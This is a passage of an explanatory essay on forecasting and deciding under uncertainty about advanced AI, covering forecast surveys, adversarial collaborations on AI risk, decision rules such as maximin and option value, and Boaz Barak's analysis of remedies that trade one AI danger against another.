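The arithmetic is hardest to apply to tiny probabilities. Carlsmith imagines someone being pressed for the chance that the next president will be a potato. The person says one in 10^50, then changes it to one in 10^40. By the rule, the chance of a rise that large was at most one in ten billion, yet the person only thought about it for another second. Carlsmith argues that people don't have a complete set of probabilities in their heads, so it is silly to fault them for this kind of inconsistency. He thinks rough numbers for AI risk are still worth arguing about, because that question is much less absurd.

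The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million, and later said even that was too high. Someone with that estimate can give at most a one in 50,000 chance that they will ever raise it to 1%. If such a person thought impressive AI models were likely, and felt even slightly worried when the models arrived, the original estimate could not have been right.

Thorstad's deeper objection is that estimating AI risk at all may not make good methodological sense. Carlsmith suspects this is their main disagreement, and he doesn't settle it. The objection has some force, because the rule can show that a set of numbers is inconsistent but not which one to change. The woman with the ticket could restore consistency by deciding that a scary smart model would be only 20% dangerous. But someone who refuses to give numbers can still say what would change their mind and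 whether they expect to see it. If they expect to see it soon, they have a reason to change their mind somewhat now.

Carlsmith also warns against using the rule to defend an old mistake. If a man whose estimate is one in five million starts to think that 20% is right, his earlier self would have given that change a one-in-a-million chance. He should still change his estimate if the evidence supports 20%. Carlsmith recommends saying "oops" and moving on, and he suspects that embarrassment and group loyalty prevent people from doing so more than logic does.

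### Whether forecasts have drifted as AI improved

Carlsmith predicted that people would become more worried each time they met a better model, although they could have seen it coming. Repeated surveys give this mixed support:

| Who answered | What they forecast | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Year with an even chance of human-level AI | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
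| AI researchers | Chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% (2016 and 2022) | 5% (2023) |
| LEAP experts | AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale | 7.86 (2025) | 8.06 (2026) |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | 7.50 (2025) | 7.89 (2026) |
| LEAP members of the public | The same | 7.18 (2025) | 7.25 (2026) |

The researchers' forecasts come from AI Impacts, which surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that the expected date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to about 2059. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the next survey, and its full title describes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

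The rule applies to credence in a fixed claim, such as "by 2040", so a median date can still change predictably. But waiting normally pushes it later. If someone gives human-level AI a 5% chance each year, her median date is always about fourteen years away, so it moves back a year for every year without success. A jump to an earlier date therefore suggests that researchers had learned something surprising, or that they hadn't intuitively grasped the significance of trends they already knew about. Sarma and colleagues add that the wording of survey questions can change the answers substantially, and that researchers optimistic about their field may be more likely to take part.

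The risk estimate stayed at 5% in all three surveys even though the forecast dates changed, although AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that one wording in 2023 produced 10%. A steady risk estimate can be consistent with changing dates, because the risk question was about the effects of advanced AI whenever it came. The steady estimate is still evidence against a general rise in fear, at least among researchers up to 2023.

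LEAP is a better test because it asked the same people the same question twice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026. The scale runs up to 10, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) who answered both times, the average rose as AI improved, but individual answers moved in different directions. About 74% of them changed by no more than a point, while 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point.

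Public feelings about AI have also moved in different directions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes polls in 30 countries. In many of these countries, more people said in 2025 than in 2022 that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Americans became more concerned about AI over much the same period.

The clearest drift is in forecasts of what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 forecasts from a 2022 tournament and found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same for the following years. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and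 that by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems. He had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

Forecasters who revise often have been surprised too. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought forward their forecasts for AI that could replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That was in April 2026, and in August they moved their dates slightly earlier again. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought AI would probably be able to replace a company's researchers during 2027. METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance of such a large speed-up from AI by November.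 A surprise that big can justify a large revision, but it is also a reason to doubt the model, and the forecasters are now looking for errors in it.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement by employees of AI companies. In a comment on it, Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote that the speed of progress keeps surprising her however often she updates her predictions. If each of her forecasts were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of six in a row being too low would be 1 in 64. But AI forecasts are not independent, because one change in the underlying trend can make all of them too low. Todd thinks this is much of what happened to his own forecasts. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would last. Many of his forecasts assumed a rate between the old one and the faster one, and the faster one lasted.

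He says that he corrected for this by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. Other forecasters could make the same correction, but only when forecasting AI's abilities. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a group of forecasters' predictions for 2025 were about right on test scores, too low on revenue and too high on public attention. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected little effect on national output and employment by late 2026.

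## Choosing when the probabilities are guesses

Carlsmith's rule can expose probabilities that contradict one another, but two people with consistent probabilities can still disagree about whether to welcome abundant AI. Governments have to set taxes and safety rules, and students have to choose what to study, while the probabilities are still guesses.

### What people disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the points at which optimists and pessimists part ways. They took eight years of interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many scientists and technology executives, and used AI models to pick out 1,943 conclusions about AI's effects and the claims behind each. They sorted the claims into present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values, then compared optimists with pessimists on the same topic. The table gives rough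 shares of what opponents disagreed about, and definitions account for most of the rest:

| Debate | Facts | Forecasts | Causes | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 19% | 26% | 40% | 11% |
| Jobs | 8% | 48% | 38% | 7% |
| Human relationships | 7% | 11% | 42% | 33% |

Opponents seldom disagreed about present facts. In the debate about jobs, they mostly disagreed about whether new work would replace the old, as it did after earlier inventions. Values mattered more in the debate about AI companions, where guests could agree that a chatbot made people less lonely and still disagree about whether it was a real friend. That debate had the fewest conclusions, so the figures for it are the least certain.

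In separate interviews, Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs. They disagreed on two questions of cause and effect, which were whether the gains would spread or concentrate and whether displaced workers would recover without government help. They also disagreed on two questions of value, which were whether the change was worth the harm to social stability and whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent action. Evidence about wages and ownership could settle the first two disagreements, but the other two would remain even if both men accepted the same forecast.

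Many opponents reached compatible conclusions. In the jobs debate, only 37% of optimist-pessimist pairs had conclusions that contradicted each other. For example, someone can believe both that AI will make the country richer and that many clerks will never find comparable work.

The study probably undercounts disputes about values. About three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated claim, which the AI models had to infer, and speakers left values unstated more often than anything else. Podcast guests also tend to be successful, so their arguments might be less about what each person is owed than an argument between a bookkeeper and a shareholder would be.

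Forecasters disagree about timing for similar reasons. Sarma and colleagues trace much of the dispute to whether today's methods are enough for human-level AI, how fast organisations would adopt it, and how fast it would improve after that. Some disagreements disappear once people define their terms, because one forecaster is dating the first capable system and another the transformation of the economy. But people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often still reach very different conclusions. Track records don't show whom to believe either. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 old predictions in which experts' dates for advanced AI looked no different from non-experts'.

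### Why long arguments change few minds

In spring 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with one another. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that their forecasts changed little. The sceptics' median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their views had changed for reasons other than the arguments.

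Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human thinking in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. They disagreed far more about pace. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

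These dates reflected different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Participants searched for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

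An earlier tournament had much the same result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, did little to change the views of specialists or superforecasters. In other fields, scholars who work with their opponents seem somewhat more likely to change their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% described a change in beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Evidence may also help more in disputes about wages and taxes than in disputes about extinction, because new payroll figures and election results arrive all the time.

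A single probability can also hide the reason for a disagreement. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. If you judge by those three sides, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But the three unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six. Lohn calls the lower number Belief and the higher one Plausibility, and the gap between them measures ignorance.

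He shows that people who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and at 25% could be relying on equally strong evidence for it. The sceptics would then think they also had a lot of evidence against it, while the worried group would think that almost nothing was known either way. He recommends asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for an outcome and how strong it is against. He accepts that the answers would still be guesses, but they would show whether someone who says "50%" has good evidence on both sides or none on either.

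### A choice between fast and slow

Suppose a country can choose a fast or a slow transition to abundant AI. Its institutions then either adapt, meaning that they spread the gains and keep rulers accountable, or fail. A citizen scores the four outcomes by how good she thinks they are, with today's situation at zero:

| | Institutions adapt | Institutions fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast transition** | 100 | −100 |
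| **Slow transition** | 60 | −20 |

The usual way to choose is by expected value, which is the average score weighted by probability. If institutions adapt with probability p, a fast transition is better when

100p − 100(1 − p) > 60p − 20(1 − p)

This holds when p is above 2/3. She should choose fast if she thinks the chance is 75% and slow if she thinks it is 60%, but she has no good way of telling 60% from 75%.

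Two other rules don't use p. Under maximin, she picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −100 for fast and −20 for slow, so she picks slow. Under minimax regret, she picks the option with the smaller maximum regret, where regret is how much she loses by choosing wrongly. If she goes slowly and institutions adapt, she gets 60 when she could have had 100, a regret of 40. If she goes fast and they fail, she gets −100 when she could have had −20, a regret of 80. So she picks slow again.

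Now suppose she decides that a failed fast transition would be bad but bearable, and changes its score from −100 to −40:

| Rule | Worst outcome scored −100 | Worst outcome scored −40 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Fast if p is above 67% | Fast if p is above 33% |
| Maximin | Slow | Slow |
| Minimax regret | Slow | Fast |

Someone who puts p at 50% would switch from slow to fast without changing her mind about any probability. If the worst outcome scores −L, the threshold is (L − 20)/(L + 20), so at −1,000 she would need to be 96% sure that institutions would adapt to choose fast. How bad it would be to lose democracy can matter as much to the choice as the chance that democracy survives AI, which people argue about at length.

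She can check her scores by imagining a choice between a slow transition that is certain to fail and a fast one that might succeed or fail. If she would need at least a 40% chance of success to choose the fast one, her scores fit −100. If 14% would be enough, they fit −40. Her gut reaction is useful here because the question is how much she would hate living under rulers she couldn't remove.

Maximin depends only on each option's worst case, so it would favour slow even if a successful fast transition scored a million and a failed one scored −21. With two options and two possible outcomes, minimax regret always gives the same answer as expected value with p at 50%, so it doesn't really avoid guessing. Adding an option that nobody takes can also change its answer. In the −40 version, suppose the country could also refuse the transition and score 10 either way. The largest regret is then 50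 for fast, 40 for slow and 90 for refusing, so under this rule the citizen should switch from fast to slow.

The table also assumes that institutions are equally likely to adapt at either speed. If extra time gave them an 80% chance of adapting to a slow transition, they would need a 72% chance of adapting to a fast one for it to be the better choice.

### Keeping options open

The country might also be able to start slowly and speed up later. Suppose it would learn within a few years whether its institutions were adapting. If they were, it would accelerate and end up with 90, losing a little to the delay. If they weren't, it would stay slow and end up with −20. With the worst outcome back at −100, going fast at once is better only if p is above 89%, compared with 67% before. Economists call the advantage of being able to decide later "option value".

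Option value is largest when one of the outcomes can't be undone. If the country could stop a failing fast transition early, losing 30 instead of 100, going fast would beat an ordinary slow transition whenever p was above 20%. A tax cut for AI companies is easy to reverse, but replacing the army with machines loyal to one person may be impossible to undo, so it deserves much more delay.

Waiting is worth much less if people learn little from it. The small expected effect of the best 2030 tests suggests that a few more years might not resolve the disagreement between sceptics and worriers about extinction. People could learn more about other things, such as whether a new tax on capital raises money or drives capital abroad.

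Waiting can also remove options. An elderly patient may die before a cure arrives, a risk Bostrom's timing model includes, and workers may lose the leverage they need to pass a law. A less careful rival may make the decision for a cautious country. If p is 70%, the slow start with the option to speed up is worth 57, against 40 for going fast. But if there is more than about a 22% chance that waiting takes away the country's choice and leaves it with −20, going fast is better.

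Some preparations keep open the choice to act or not. Sarma and colleagues point out that governments can wait for job losses before they pay out more unemployment insurance, but the laws, funding and offices take years to set up. A government that builds the system early can leave it unused if the losses never come.

Sarma and colleagues warn that people can justify almost any amount of precaution by assuming that preparing too early always does less harm than preparing too late. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and nobody can count the inventions that such rules discourage people from attempting.

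### One long argument or many rough ones

A decision table puts everything into one model, so a single wrong number can reverse the answer. Holden Karnofsky calls this approach sequence thinking in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker breaks a choice into questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts the conclusion that follows. A cluster thinker considers the choice from several perspectives, notes which option each one supports, and gives more weight to the perspectives that seem reliable.

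They differ most in how they treat a huge but uncertain number. In sequence thinking, a large enough number outweighs everything else, which is how a life expectancy of 1,400 years can justify almost any risk in Bostrom's calculation. A cluster thinker limits how much an uncertain argument can count, however large its numbers are. An uncertain argument that one cause matters 100,000 times as much as another gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it matters ten times as much.

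Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking usually leads to better decisions. A long chain of reasoning fails if one link is missing or much weaker than it looked. Good forecasters combine several models and become suspicious when one of them gives an extreme answer. He also gives the example of a drunk person who finds a clever argument for jumping off something high. Rechecking the argument wouldn't help much, because the person would still be drunk. It is safer to limit how far any such argument can lead.

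But he also thinks the world needs more sequence thinking. It makes assumptions visible, so other people can attack them, and it can reach conclusions that go against common opinion. Cluster thinkers usually give some weight to the idea that what seems normal is right, and Karnofsky believes most people give it far too much. This is a problem when judging a rapid transition, because someone who relied on what was normal before the industrial revolution would also have expected little change. Cluster thinking is also harder to check, because a person can hide a prejudice in the weights.

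He therefore uses sequence thinking to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice. The table above is useful for exploring, because it shows that the score for the worst outcome deserves as much thought as p. But it would be foolish to choose a country's future because p came out at 68%.

Both methods rely on intuition. A sequence thinker uses it to estimate the inputs, such as the value of a cure or the chance of a coup, while a cluster thinker uses it to weigh the whole choice. Karnofsky doubts that using it on the inputs is necessarily better.

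Suppose a minister has to decide whether AI should take over a benefits office within two years. A cost model predicts huge savings, but half its inputs are guesses. Experienced managers say that big computer projects usually run late. Lawyers say that people would struggle to appeal against a wrong decision. She also has a bad feeling about the plan but can't explain why. As a cluster thinker, she would count all four, and she wouldn't give the cost model ten times the weight if it predicted savings ten times larger. Her bad feeling should count for more if she has run such offices before. If she realizes that the feeling is the same worry the lawyers raised, she should stop counting it separately.

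### Actions whose effects nobody can foresee

A more radical doubt is that people can't tell whether any action will do more good than harm in the long run. The philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses this in *Cluelessness* (2016), starting with everyday acts. If you stop a stranger to ask the way, the delay may change which child he later conceives, and that child could become a tyrant or a great doctor. Greaves thinks this needn't trouble anyone, because you have no more reason to expect a tyrant if you stop him than if you don't. The unknown effects cancel out in your expectations.

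Greaves thinks other cases are much harder, because people sometimes have good reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness. For example, saving children's lives in a poor country may change the size of its population, which could help or harm later generations in many ways. Speeding up AI also seems to be a clear case. It could bring cures sooner and prevent a war, or it could help a small group seize power before anyone is ready. These effects have no obvious symmetry, so a person can't assume they cancel out.

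One reply is to look for actions that seem good under most assumptions. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments hire technical experts, learn to test AI systems, track what those systems can do, and set up ways to coordinate with other countries. These steps would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050, and whether or not it used today's methods. A government that could test AI systems well would be better able to speed up safe uses and stop dangerous ones.

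The reply doesn't fully answer Greaves. An action can look good in every scenario on a list and still do harm in one that nobody thought of. For example, a skilled AI agency could serve a future autocrat just as well as it served a democracy. But the reply is convincing for effects over the next ten or twenty years, which are what most voters and ministers are trying to judge. People who care mainly about the very distant future have more reason to feel clueless.

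### Remedies that make other dangers worse

Finding actions that look good under most assumptions is harder than it seems, because protecting against one danger can increase another. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, describes this problem in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on Windows on Theory. He imagines that the transition has gone very badly and asks what might have caused it. Some of his scenarios give reasons to restrict AI, while others give reasons to spread it widely.

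| Remedy | Danger it could reduce | Danger it could increase |
|---|---|---|
| Give only trusted users the best models | Attacks by terrorists or criminals | A few people with power nobody else can match |
| Give everyone the best models | Concentrated power | Biological attacks |
| Pause the training of new models | Unsafe systems | Lasting dominance by today's leading companies |
| Keep no record of what users ask | Surveillance | Hidden work on weapons |

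Suppose that restricting access would cut the chance of a major attack from 4% to 2%, but raise the chance of a lasting seizure of power from 1% to 2%. The restriction would be worthwhile only if a seizure of power were less than twice as bad as an attack. A country can usually recover from an attack but may never recover from a ruler with a loyal machine army. Many people would therefore reject the restriction at those probabilities, though they might accept it if it raised the chance of a seizure by less.

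The balance depends on the kind of misuse. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security. A small hospital can't afford security staff who work around the clock, but an AI agent could install its updates and watch for intruders, so wide access would make the hospital safer. He is less sure about biological weapons. Restrictions on what models will explain can delay the spread of dangerous knowledge, but he expects freely available models to spread it eventually. He wants governments to use the delay to detect outbreaks earlier, make vaccines faster and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

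He also doubts a pause would give society much time to adapt. Governments reacted to COVID-19 within weeks but have been slow to act on climate change, and he suspects AI may look more like climate change to them. If companies had to stop training new models but could keep selling old ones, they might compete even harder for customers. He still thinks a pause with reliable inspections should be an option, and that safety research is the best reason for one.

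In the disaster Barak considers most likely, several reactions make each other worse. Job losses turn the public against AI, and opposition slows the building of data centres. With computing power scarce, companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and a frightened government stops the public from using new models. The best systems remain in use only in AI companies and national security. Rival states fear what the others are hiding, until one believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first. Each step is a response to a real problem, but the scenario is a long chain of guesses, so it is better as a warning about how reactions could combine than as a forecast.

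Barak himself prefers narrow restrictions on specific, measurable dangers, combined with wide access and close monitoring for misuse. He argues that if an AI system is reliable enough for the army or for training its successor, its developer should be able to make it safe for the public. This doesn't quite follow, because many more people will try to abuse a system with a billion users. Barak's employer also makes money from wide access, but people with no stake in AI companies share his worry about restrictions, including many who fear coups.

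He thinks some steps would help in most of his scenarios, such as research on controlling AI and laws against using it for mass surveillance. He particularly wants legislatures, courts and journalists to have powerful AI, because the US executive branch has adopted it faster than the other branches. An AI inspector could read secret files, report only illegal acts, and then have its memory erased. Officials couldn't hide wrongdoing from it in a huge volume of documents. The inspector would need reliable safety tests, which don't yet exist, and a court or parliament with the power to act on its reports.
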